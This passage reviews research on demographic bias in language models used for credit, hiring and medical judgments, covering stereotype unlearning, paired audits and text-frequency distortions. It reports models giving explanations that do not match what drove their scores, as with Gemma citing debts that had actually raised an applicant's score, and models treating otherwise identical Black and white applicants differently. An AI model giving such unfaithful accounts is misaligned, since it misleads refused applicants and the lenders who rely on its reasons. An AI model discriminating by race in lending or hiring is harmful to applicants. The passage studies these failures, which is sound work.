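The early experiments used small models and mostly text or images. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) tested the lender's situation more directly in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. They reduced gender stereotypes in three instruction-tuned models, then fine-tuned the models with LoRA on tables about income, employment and credit.

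To measure intrinsic bias, they asked questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and compared the probabilities of the answers "women" and "men". They then trained each model to reduce the difference, using a loss with four parts:

loss = −λ₁ L_unlearn + λ₂ L_learn + λ₃ L_gap + λ₄ L_norm

The unlearning term makes the stereotyped answer less likely, and the learning term makes the opposite answer more likely. The gap term is the squared difference between the two probabilities, so minimising it brings them closer. The last term penalises changes in the model's answers to neutral questions. The λ's set the weight of each term.

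The gap term matters because pushing a model away from a stereotype can push it too far. Without that term, Gemma went from choosing the stereotyped answer 81% of the time to almost never choosing it, which is just as unbalanced. With all four terms, the two answers became nearly equally likely in every model.

| Model | Stereotyped answer, before | Stereotyped answer, after | Gap before | Gap after |
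|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.780 | 0.530 | 0.560 | 0.059 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.807 | 0.454 | 0.614 | 0.092 |
| Phi-3 Mini, 3.8 billion | 0.709 | 0.486 | 0.418 | 0.029 |

These averages may overstate how balanced the models became. The published gaps match the difference between the two average probabilities, so a strong lean towards women on one question could cancel out a lean towards men on another. The improvement was also smaller on questions from other sources. On CrowS-Pairs, a collection of sentence pairs about stereotypes, Llama's gap fell from 0.616 to 0.427, and Phi's from 0.631 to 0.600.

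Arzaghi and colleagues then fine-tuned the original and balanced versions of each model on three public datasets. The models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 (Adult), whether a person has a job (ACS Employment), and whether an applicant is a good credit risk (German Credit). The table shows the gaps between men and women before and after balancing, with the equalized odds gap calculated as the sum of its two parts.

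| Dataset | Model | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Llama | 0.308 → 0.303 | 0.300 → 0.280 |
| Adult | Gemma | 0.313 → 0.303 | 0.315 → 0.280 |
| Adult | Phi | 0.342 → 0.331 | 0.399 → 0.362 |
| ACS Employment | Llama | 0.051 → 0.045 | 0.275 → 0.265 |
| ACS Employment | Gemma | 0.047 → 0.039 | 0.258 → 0.244 |
| ACS Employment | Phi | 0.075 → 0.073 | 0.318 → 0.288 |
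| German Credit | Llama | 0.050 → 0.118 | 0.130 → 0.240 |
| German Credit | Gemma | 0.107 → 0.078 | 0.221 → 0.167 |
| German Credit | Phi | 0.138 → 0.070 | 0.214 → 0.109 |

On the two larger datasets, every downstream gap shrank slightly. Balancing had removed 85% to 93% of the intrinsic gap, but the equalized odds gap fell by only 4% to 11%, as one would expect if the downstream difference came mainly from the fine-tuning data. Accuracy hardly changed.

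Demographic parity is a poor measure of stereotyping on ACS Employment. In the records used, 51% of the men and 41% of the women had jobs, so a perfect classifier would have a demographic parity gap of 0.10. The fine-tuned models had smaller gaps than that even before balancing.

Llama on German Credit is the clearest exception. Both of its gaps roughly doubled, even though the difference in its accuracy for men and women fell from 0.146 to 0.084. But the dataset has only 1,000 applicants. If a test set contained 60 women and 140 men and the model approved about 80% of each, chance alone would typically move the demographic parity gap by about 6 percentage points. Llama's increase and Phi's large improvement could both be noise. The fine-tuned models were also only 64% to 68% accurate on this dataset. Because 70% of the applicants are good risks, approving everyone would be more accurate,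 so these models' gaps are little guide to those of a useful credit system.

The reported significance tests are based only on the direction of each change, not its size. Both demographic parity and equalized odds improved in eight of nine comparisons. If each direction were equally likely, eight or more improvements would occur with probability 10/512, or about 0.02. This is reasonable evidence of a consistent effect, although the nine comparisons share models and datasets and so aren't fully independent.

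Arzaghi and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on frozen features, and the improvements were about as small as with LoRA. On ACS Employment, for example, the equalized odds gap fell by 0.010 to 0.026 with frozen features and by 0.010 to 0.030 with LoRA. So there is no sign that LoRA erased an effect that frozen features preserved.

The researchers did not fine-tune control models that had received the same amount of training on the same questions without being balanced. Some of the downstream change could therefore come from the additional training rather than from weaker stereotypes. The study is still better evidence than a correlation between intrinsic and downstream bias, because the researchers changed the intrinsic bias and then measured the downstream bias.

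### Adding counterfactual records

A lender can also correct an association by adding local data that contradict it. In counterfactual data augmentation, the lender copies each training record and changes the person's sex but not the outcome. Related details change too, so a husband becomes a wife. Because the people in each pair of records differ only in sex and have the same outcome, training on both records pushes the model away from using sex in its predictions.

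The copies supply the cases whose absence let the two-weight model keep its prior. But because they are invented, they also build in the assumption that sex makes no difference to repayment, and the model learns this whether or not it is true. For a protected characteristic, that may be what the lender wants. Inventing a salaried farmer for every seasonal fisherman would be harder to justify, because the lender doesn't know whether that farmer would have repaid.

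The added records had uneven effects in the experiments by Arzaghi and colleagues. For Phi on Adult, they reduced the equalized odds gap from 0.399 to 0.305, while balancing the model reduced it only to 0.362. Using both reduced it to 0.295. For Llama on ACS Employment, the added records did not change this gap. For Gemma on Adult, the published results with and without the added records are identical to three decimal places on every measure, which is surprising for a model trained on twice as many rows.

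Across all nine comparisons, combining the two methods gave the most consistent improvement. Augmentation doubles the training time and has to be repeated for every dataset, while a developer needs to balance a model only once. Augmentation also doesn't remove differences that reach the model through other columns. If women in the records work fewer hours, a model can still predict lower incomes for them without using sex.

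### Prompting, fine-tuning and conventional models

*Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (Liu, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of adapting GPT-3.5, now an old model. One of its datasets, COMPAS, records whether criminal defendants in the United States were arrested again within two years. The table shows the gap between African-American defendants and others in the share the model predicted would not reoffend. The last column includes only defendants who did not in fact reoffend.

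| Method | Demographic parity gap | Equality of opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 0.423 | 0.334 |
| GPT-3.5, 50 examples in the prompt | 0.252 | 0.214 |
| GPT-3.5, 50 examples with reversed labels | 0.028 | 0.077 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 0.193 | 0.148 |
| Random forest | 0.271 | 0.199 |
| Small neural network | 0.280 | 0.201 |

With no examples, GPT-3.5 could rely only on its prior, and the gap was large. Local data reduced the gap, and after fine-tuning it was smaller than in the conventional models. The same happened on the Adult dataset, where the equality of opportunity gap between men and women fell from 0.483 with no examples to 0.071 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.123 for the neural network. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which describes fine-tuned GPT-3.5 as less fair than conventional models.

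Liu and colleagues took the small gaps with reversed labels as further evidence that the bias was inherent in the model. That inference is weak because a model that guesses at random has no gap between groups either. Reversed labels taught the model the wrong answers, and its accuracy on COMPAS fell to 48% for African-American defendants and 41% for the others. Reversing every label also reverses any association in the local examples, so the test changes the local evidence as well as the model's accuracy.

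Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, made a broader comparison using newer models and three datasets: Adult, COMPAS and a set of credit card clients. The results below for conventional models are averages over four kinds. None of the models in the table had a special correction for bias.

| Demographic parity gap | Conventional models | GPT-4o-mini, no examples | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
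|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | 0.181 | 0.262 | 0.168 | 0.203 |
| Adult, by race | 0.098 | 0.213 | 0.093 | 0.122 |
| COMPAS, by sex | 0.284 | 0.236 | 0.224 | 0.134 |
| COMPAS, by race | 0.287 | 0.608 | 0.432 | 0.229 |
| Credit card default, by sex | 0.021 | 0.087 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| Credit card default, by age | 0.053 | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.022 |

Fine-tuning brought GPT-4o-mini close to the conventional models on Adult and the credit card data, regardless of where it had started. We would expect this if the local records had largely replaced its prior.

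Race in COMPAS is different because the fine-tuned model's gap of 0.432 lies between the 0.608 it had with no examples and the 0.287 of the conventional models. If 0.608 reflected only the prior and 0.287 only the local data, the prior weight would be (0.432 − 0.287) / (0.608 − 0.287), or about 0.45. The same calculation for equality of opportunity gives 0.70. These weights are only suggestive, because a conventional model may not learn what a language model without a prior would learn from the same records.

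The choice of model can matter a lot: after fine-tuning for the same task, Qwen's racial gap was about half of GPT-4o-mini's. Different priors may explain this, but so may differences in training or in how readily each model gives a favourable prediction. Qwen's lower F1 score (0.59, against 0.67) suggests that its predictions were more skewed towards one answer, which can shrink a gap without making predictions about individuals more accurate.

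A racial gap persisted in GPT-4o-mini after ordinary fine-tuning. Li and colleagues reduced it from 0.432 to 0.117 by adjusting the local training records before fine-tuning to weaken the records' correlation with race. The F1 score stayed almost the same.

Conventional models also benefited from such corrections. Across the six tasks, language models fine-tuned on corrected data were not significantly fairer on any measure than conventional models with corrections, and each fine-tuning run cost about $8 and took about an hour. Li and colleagues also found that the choice of test data can make a model look fairer. Across nine prompting methods on Adult, the average demographic parity gap between men and women was 0.074 on a test set with equal numbers of each sex and each outcome, but 0.162 on a test set with the natural mix. A lender should ask which kind of test set a vendor used.

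### Separating a stereotyped prior from stereotyped records

A stereotype in the prior and a stereotype in the records can produce exactly the same decisions. Suppose the pretrained model alone would approve 10 percentage points fewer women than men, and a model trained only on the lender's records would do the same. If w is the prior weight, the adapted model's gap is

w × 10 + (1 − w) × 10 = 10

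for every value of w. The lender sees a gap of 10 points and can't tell whether to replace the model or correct the records.

A study has to vary the model and the records separately to find out whether stereotypes survive fine-tuning. The table shows the expected gaps, in percentage points, if the prior weight is 0.2.

| | Original records | Records with no gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10 | 2 |
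| Balanced model | 8 | 0 |

Here most of the gap comes from the records. With a prior weight of 0.8, the 2 and the 8 would change places.

In the toxic comment experiment, pretraining and the fine-tuning comments were each enough to produce much of the original pattern of bias. When Steed and colleagues removed the pretraining, much of the pattern remained (a correlation of 0.64) because the model learned it from the comments. When they instead removed the comments that mentioned identity groups, nearly all of it remained because the pretrained model already had it. The pattern vanished only when they removed both. Someone who had tried each change alone might have concluded that neither source mattered.

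Random weights are a crude substitute for a balanced model because they remove useful knowledge along with the stereotype. The model with random weights was 67% accurate on the comments, compared with 94% for the pretrained one. It is better to compare two pretrained models that differ only in the association being studied, as Salman and colleagues did when they pretrained image models with and without the yellow squares. A lender can't pretrain a language model twice, but it can approximate this comparison by balancing an open model on questions about the group, as Arzaghi and colleagues did, and then fine-tuning both the original and balanced versions.

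The evaluation should test all four combinations on the same real applicants and repeat each run several times, because chance alone can move a gap by several points. It also needs enough applicants from each group, especially the rare ones, where the prior tends to last longest. Forty fishermen, for example, would be enough to measure only the largest gaps.

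## Lending and hiring: what models assume about applicants

A lender that rents a commercial model usually can't rebalance it and fine-tune both versions, so it can't compare models and records in all four combinations. It can still run a paired audit, which needs only the model's answers. The lender submits each application twice, changing only a sign of group membership, so a consistent difference between the answers can't come from income, experience or credit history. Approval gaps between real men and women are harder to interpret because the two groups may differ in all of those respects.

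For yes-or-no decisions, only the pairs with different answers matter. If there are N pairs, b in which only the White applicant succeeds and c in which only the Black applicant does, then

gap = (b − c) / N

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) submitted 24,024 pairs of job applications to GPT-3.5-turbo. The model chose only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points (510/24,024). If the names had made no difference, the 1,396 pairs with different answers would have split about evenly. A count of 953 is more than 13 standard deviations above the expected 698, so chance can't explain the gap.

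A paired audit misses unfairness caused by details that both versions of an application share. Both versions of a fisherman's loan application say "fisherman", so a penalty for fishing lowers both scores and the audit finds no gap. A lender can pair applications that differ only in occupation, but it then has to decide how much difference in score is justified, because occupation may affect repayment.

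### Mortgage applications that differ only in race

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) ran a paired audit on 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022. They made six versions of each, describing the applicant as Black or white, with a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The model had no fine-tuning for the task, and the prompt contained no past loans.

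GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants, and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. A 61-point rise in credit score raised the approval rate by 4.3 percentage points, so being described as Black lowered the approval rate about as much as a 120-point drop in credit score. The gap in interest rates was equivalent to a drop of about 30 points.

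The gap was larger for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, it was 13.3 percentage points for approval and 0.47 percentage points for the interest rate. On an average loan of $334,000, that rate difference would cost a Black borrower an extra $35,700 or so over 30 years.

Lenders rarely tell a model an applicant's race, so Bowen and colleagues also tested weaker signs of it.

| Sign of race in the prompt | Approval gap (percentage points) | Interest rate gap (percentage points) |
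|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Typically Black or white name | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| City with the highest or lowest Black share in the state | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.06 |

The much smaller name result is a better guide to what might happen in practice. Names and cities can also suggest wealth or class, so race may not fully explain these gaps.

The researchers repeated the main test, with race stated, on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All eight suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants. The average gap in approvals was equivalent to 52 points of credit score, but it varied widely between models. The two Llama 3 models approved at least 99% of applications, which left almost no room for a gap. All eight models date from early 2024 or before, so the sizes of the gaps may not apply to current models.

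When Bowen and colleagues added "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap disappeared and its interest rate gap fell by 60%, to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest rate gap.

The instruction also lowered the rates suggested for white applicants by 0.11 points, so it changed more than the treatment of race. Bowen and colleagues tested it only on prompts that stated the applicant's race, where a model can easily tell what to ignore. It may work less well when only a name suggests race. An instruction also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the association may still exist in them even when approvals are equal.

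### How closely the model matched real lenders

In a separate test, Bowen and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo with real lenders on 1,000 loans with known credit scores, leaving race out of the prompt. Lenders had approved all the loans, so the test covers interest rates but not refusals.

The model's suggested rates were strongly related to the premiums lenders had charged. They depended mostly on the credit score, and less on the borrower's debts and the size of the loan relative to the property's value, as lenders' rates usually do. General text evidently contains enough about mortgages for a model to reproduce this pattern without any local records, but that doesn't help a lender whose borrowers depart from it.

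The suggested rates also predicted which borrowers would fall behind. A one-standard-deviation increase in the model's rate was associated with a 5.9-percentage-point higher chance of being at least 30 days late, compared with 2.7 points for the lenders' own premiums. But the model's rate added no significant predictive power once the researchers controlled for credit score. The model's rates may mostly have reflected the credit score, which was in the prompt. This is a simpler explanation than the researchers' view that the model can infer credit risk from limited information.

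In slides with the same title, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) use borrowers' true race to show how much more interest Black borrowers paid, or would have paid under the model's suggestions.

| Who set the rate | Extra interest for Black borrowers | After adjusting for credit score, debt and loan-to-value ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Real lenders | 0.15 points | 0.03 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo, race not stated | 0.30 points | 0.06 points |
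| GPT-4 Turbo, race stated | 0.68 points | 0.43 points |

When the prompt left out the word "Black", the model behaved much as the lenders did, and differences in credit risk explained nearly all of the gap. Adding the word produced a large gap that those differences did not explain.

The researchers argue that this remaining gap would not increase profits, because Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference in late payment was 1.1 points with a standard error of 4.2, so the true difference could be several points in either direction. A larger sample might show whether the higher rates reflect a difference in risk.

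### Loans in Ghana, Germany and the United States

US mortgage lending is a common subject in English text, so a model's general knowledge may fit it unusually well. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models on loan datasets from Ghana, Germany and the United States. They included either no labelled examples or two to eight in each prompt, and did not fine-tune any model on the loans.

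With no examples and the default data format, none of the language models beat a simple logistic regression trained on the local records. Most did no better than a rule that approved everyone or refused everyone. Adding examples improved performance by 4.9% to 59.6%. Performance also depended on the format used to turn each row into text, and no format was best for every country and model.

Two of the ten models were versions of FinMA, a model fine-tuned on general financial tasks. One of them had the largest equality of opportunity gap between men and women on the German data, at 0.16. Azime and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on financial data may amplify historical gender bias.

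Their results don't establish this. They did not test the model FinMA was made from, so they can't separate the effect of the financial training from what that model already did. In their comparison, a program that guessed at random had a gap of 0.38 on the same data, so a gap of 0.16 is very weak evidence of a learned bias.

At the other extreme, Llama 3 8B had a gap of zero in all three countries, as did the rules that gave everyone the same answer. A lender could easily mistake a gap of zero for fairness.

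### A racial gap that reversed in hiring

Gao and colleagues used job applications for 6,006 real entry-level jobs in the United States. Each pair of candidates had the same education and work history, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White one. The researchers prompted fourteen models, released between 2023 and 2026, to decide whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. They used no examples or fine-tuning.

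In the table, positive numbers mean the model favoured White or male candidates, and negative numbers mean it favoured Black or female ones.

| OpenAI model | Release | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

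None of the thirteen models released from 2024 onwards significantly favoured White candidates. Nine significantly favoured Black candidates, although two of those results would not be significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The largest reversal was in Llama 3.1 8B, at −3.01 points, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B had no significant gap.

Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12-point gap in invitation rates between White and Black candidates was larger than the 1.6-point gap in a field experiment with human employers. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-3.5-turbo invited 91% of all candidates. Its gap is small relative to that rate, but it means the model rejected Black candidates about a quarter more often than White ones.

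Pretraining text alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. The text from which earlier models could learn to favour White applicants still existed in 2024. Newer text might dilute that association, but it is hard to see why it would make so many developers' models favour Black candidates instead. Post-training is a more direct explanation, since developers use it to discourage discriminatory answers and can overcorrect. Arzaghi and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Gemma to avoid a gender stereotype without also training it to balance the two answers.

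Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation. They compared finished models that differ in size and pretraining text as well as in post-training, and only one of the fourteen dates from 2023. Wang, Shen and Thaler provide better evidence. They found that post-training greatly increased a small existing advantage for Black candidates, which suggests that pretraining and post-training both contribute to the gap in a finished model.

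The direction of the gap also seems to depend on the task. GPT-3.5 models favoured white applicants in both the mortgage and the hiring audits. But other models from 2024 still disadvantaged Black mortgage applicants, while models from the same year favoured Black job candidates or had no significant gap. One possible reason is that post-training covered hiring more thoroughly than lending, but this is a guess, because the two audits mostly used different models and different signs of race. A good result in a hiring audit doesn't show that a model is safe to use for loans.

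### Unstable decisions behind an average gap of zero

GPT-5.4-mini had no significant racial gap, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 pairs (7.4%), a larger share than GPT-3.5-turbo's 5.8%. Unlike GPT-3.5-turbo's, these decisions split almost evenly, with 871 favouring the White candidate and 904 the Black candidate, so they nearly cancelled out in the average.

A rejected candidate will find little comfort in knowing that the same model rejected someone else for the opposite reason. The names may not have caused all of these differences, because a model can change a close decision when it is run on the same application again, even with settings meant to make its output repeatable.

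*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a candidate's name changes a model's summary of their résumé. Four models wrote nearly one million summaries of artificial résumés in which only the name was changed. Each summary had three sentences of facts and one sentence assessing how well the candidate suited the job. The facts hardly changed with the name. The assessment usually stayed similar too, but occasionally changed a lot. For one candidate for chief executive, Llama wrote "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's name.

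When changing the name on an application produced an unusually large change in wording, rerunning the model with the same name also produced one in 72% to 88% of cases. Most of the instability therefore came from applications that the model described inconsistently regardless of the name.

The researchers then had two of the same four models, Gemma and GPT-4o-mini, score the candidates from 1 to 10. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results using either the original résumés or summaries written by Gemma. Each set contains eight versions of one application, with names suggesting different races and sexes.

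| What GPT-4o-mini read | Sets with any difference in score | Sets with a difference of 2 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Original résumé, with the name | 47.4% | 5.4% |
| Evaluative sentence only | 57.1% | 14.0% |
| Full summary | 40.2% | 5.9% |

GPT-4o-mini consistently gave some racial groups higher scores than others when it scored the original résumés. This pattern disappeared when it scored only the evaluative sentences, which almost never contained the candidate's name. But scores for the same candidate then varied more, because small changes in wording had a greater effect. Scores based on full summaries were about as stable as those based on the original résumés, so an employer that uses summaries should keep the facts in them.

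The findings also suggest an inexpensive safeguard. An employer can run each application twice, unchanged, and have a person review it if the two results differ. This would catch most applications whose result would change under a different name, and the employer wouldn't need to know anyone's race.

### Checking that a model can judge applicants at all

A model can also show no gap between groups because it barely distinguishes between candidates. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested this on thirteen chatbot versions from eight companies, all now old. In the first part of the study, the chatbots scored three résumés from 1 to 100, with different names or with the name removed. The results showed no single direction of bias. One version of Gemini scored an underqualified candidate 8 to 24 points lower whenever the résumé had a name, whatever race or sex it suggested. A version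 of Claude usually scored the better-qualified candidates higher when their résumés had names than when the names were removed.

In the second part, Webster had the chatbots score the same résumés for jobs they didn't fit. For a job in human resources, one version of ChatGPT gave 83 to the human resources résumé, 61 to one from a call centre manager at a bank and 24 to one from a finance manager. A version of Grok gave them 92, 92 and 89. In the first part, the same version of Grok had shown no name effect on two of the three résumés. That result is weak evidence of fairness, since the model also scored relevant and irrelevant experience almost equally.

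An audit should therefore include some pairs that differ in a real qualification. Bowen and colleagues did this by varying credit scores, which let them express the effect of race in points of credit score. If the qualification has no effect on the model's answer, a racial gap of zero is meaningless.

Models may also infer too much from legitimate qualifications. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), by Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues at the recruitment company Malt, examines how much weight a general model gives to each part of a candidate's profile. The model gave weight to skills and experience, but it also drew conclusions from some features that went beyond how well they matched the job. An employer can check such conclusions only against its own records of how people performed.

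### Models trained on an organisation's own outcomes

Few published studies appear to fine-tune a general model on a lender's or employer's own outcomes and then compare it with the original model. The closest studies compare different models.

In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) compared nine prompted language models with Match Score, a model sold by their employer, Eightfold, and trained on past hiring data. The models predicted which candidates would get an interview, an offer or a job, based on about 10,000 real applications with names and other personal details removed. Match Score had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the best language models.

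The fairness measure was the selection rate of the least-selected racial group divided by that of the most-selected group. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Match Score's ratio was 0.957, while the language models' ratios ranged from 0.640 to 0.809.

This test needs careful reading because Eightfold was evaluating its own product. Recruiters who use the software may see its scores before they decide whom to interview, which would make their decisions easier for Match Score to predict. Match Score also has built-in safeguards against bias, so its better ratio may come from those rather than from local data.

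The ratios can mislead because they compare only the groups with the lowest and highest selection rates. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.774 compares Native American candidates with Asian ones, but it selected 65.9% of Black candidates and 68.5% of White ones, a ratio of 0.96. The study was not a paired audit, so some of the differences may reflect candidates' actual experience.

In lending, *LendNova* describes a language model built to predict credit default, but compares it with an industry baseline. Neither study shows how training on local outcomes affects a general model's assumptions. To find out, an organisation would have to run the same paired audit on one model before and after fine-tuning it on the organisation's own records. If the gap changed by more than it varies between repeated training runs, the fine-tuning would be the cause.

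### Reasons for refusing a loan

US law requires lenders to give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit. A language model can easily write a plausible reason because general text contains many examples, but that reason may have little to do with the score.

In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) used 396,000 loans from LendingClub, a US online lender, to compare three small language models with LightGBM, a boosted-tree method. They trained LightGBM on 80% of the loans and asked the language models, without examples or fine-tuning, for the probability that a borrower would repay. LightGBM had an AUC of 0.73, while the language models scored between 0.61 and 0.67. The prompt may matter too. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), GPT scored only 0.505 on LendingClub loans, about the same as guessing, with a first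 prompt that told it to act as the borrower.

AlMarri and colleagues then used SHAP to measure what drove each model's predictions. SHAP replaces some of a borrower's details with values typical of other borrowers, records how the prediction changes, and averages each detail's effect over many combinations. The table shows the average size of that effect on the predicted probability of repayment.

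| Detail | LightGBM | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub's grade, A to G | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
| Finer grade, A1 to G5 | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| Interest rate | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| Length of the loan | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| Debt relative to income | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.006 |

All three language models relied most on the simple letter grade, where anyone can guess that an A is better than a G. LightGBM relied on the finer grade, which gives the same information in more detail. It also learned from the records that the length of the loan mattered, whereas the language models almost ignored it.

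The researchers also asked each language model whether a given detail makes repayment more or less likely. In all three models' answers, high debt made it less likely. This matched the SHAP results for Llama and Qwen, but the results for Gemma showed that high debt sometimes raised the predicted chance of repayment. If a lender had asked Gemma why it had refused an applicant with large debts, the model's answer might have cited the debts even though they had raised that applicant's score.

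The published comparison with SHAP is limited because it uses only the models' answers about each detail in general, not their explanations of each loan estimate, and it covers only two details closely. SHAP also has trouble with details that overlap, such as the two grades, because it tests combinations that never occur, like a grade of A with a finer grade of G5. But the mismatch is enough to show that a lender shouldn't copy a model's stated reason into a refusal letter without checking it.

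A lender can check a model's stated reason for a refusal by changing one detail of the application at a time, much as in a paired audit. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 8%, and its model gives a fisherman a risk of 12%, citing his debts as the reason. When the lender lowers his debts to a typical level, the risk falls only to 11.7%. When it restores the debts and changes his occupation to electrician, the risk falls to 7%, which shows that the refusal depended on his occupation. If the refusal letter cited his debts, he might spend a year paying them off and then be refused again. The same check works on a fine-tuned model, since it needs only the model's predictions.

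### Current rules on discrimination and local data

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US federal law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), amended the regulation's provisions on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The duty to give reasons for a refusal is not among the changes the rule lists.

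Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms one group more than another. Under a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't prohibit this. The Bureau had never taken that position in the nearly 50 years since the law began, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that it is unclear whether courts will agree.

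The change affects which test matters most under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Act still prohibits treating applicants differently because of race. A paired audit tests for this by checking whether a model gives a Black applicant a worse answer than an otherwise identical white applicant. If the model instead penalises an occupation that is more common among Black applicants, the harm comes through a neutral detail. According to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the consumer law centre NCLC, the Bureau has removed liability for that kind of harm. Whatever the rule requires, a lender that wants to avoid such harm still has to compare outcomes between groups.

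Gao and colleagues report that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face a class action. The plaintiffs say its screening algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older job applicants. New York City already requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias.

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems for recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 10, the data used to train and test these systems must reflect the place and circumstances of their intended use, as far as their purpose requires. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so organisations should check which date now applies.

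Even if the fishing lender fine-tunes a model on suitable data from its own loans, the model could still judge the lender's 40 fishermen mostly by pretraining text about other places.

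## Medicine: disease frequencies learned from text and from patients

Health surveys measure how common many diseases are among men, women and different racial groups. Researchers can compare those figures with how often text links a disease to a group and how strongly a model associates the two. This makes a model's predictions easier to check in medicine than in lending, where lenders seldom learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

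### How writing about a disease distorts its frequency

Text reflects what writers choose to mention. Suppose doctors publish 100 case reports on a disease, 80 about white patients and 20 about Black patients. If they state the patient's race in 5% of the reports on white patients and 40% of those on Black patients, the reports identify 4 patients as white and 8 as Black. An estimate based on those mentions would put the share of Black patients at two thirds, when the true share is one fifth.

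In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) looked for such distortions in RedPajama, a public recreation of the text Meta used to train its first Llama model. They searched it for mentions of 18 diseases and counted the racial and gender terms within 50 words of each. Only 8% of mentions had a racial term nearby, while 43% had a gender term.

| Group | Share of racial terms near a disease | Share of US population |
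|---|---|---|
| White | 37.7% | 57.8% |
| Black | 45.7% | 12.1% |
| Hispanic | 7.9% | 18.7% |
| Asian | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Native American | 2.3% | 0.7% |

Higher rates of some diseases among Black people explain only part of the difference. For every disease except hepatitis B, the Black share of mentions was larger than the Black share of actual patients. Hansen and colleagues suggest that writers often assume a patient is white and name a race mainly when the patient isn't white. Some matches may also refer to the colour black.

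### Comparing text, models and surveys

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) tested the Pythia and Mamba models, which were pretrained only on The Pile, a public 825-gigabyte collection of English text. For 89 diseases, they counted how often each demographic group appeared near the disease in The Pile. They then measured the probability each model assigned to sentences such as "Diabetes patients are usually Hispanic in America". Comparable official US prevalence figures were available for only 15 of the diseases.

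Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings of the groups agree. It is 1 when they agree on every pair of groups, −1 when they disagree on every pair, and 0 when they agree as often as they disagree. Tau between the models' rankings and the rankings by real prevalence was close to 0 for both race and sex. The models' rankings usually matched the text somewhat better than they matched real prevalence, especially for sex, but they often disagreed with the text too. Larger models followed the text's gender pattern less closely than small ones.

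For race, this comparison mixes how common a disease is within a group with the group's share of all patients. Suppose a disease affects 15% of Native Americans and 8% of white Americans. Among 10,000 Americans, about 10 patients would be Native American and 463 would be white. The disease is nearly twice as common among Native Americans, but a patient is far more likely to be white. A model that judged the test sentence correctly would therefore score badly against a ranking by prevalence. Raw counts of mentions also favour large groups, and Chen and colleagues had no workable way to separate references to white patients from other uses of the word, such as "white blood cell". They found that white was the most mentioned race for 87 of the 89 diseases, whereas Hansen and colleagues found more Black terms than white ones in their collection.

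The comparison by sex avoids most of this problem because the two groups are about the same size. With only two groups, an average tau near 0 means a model picked the right sex for about half the diseases, which is no better than chance.

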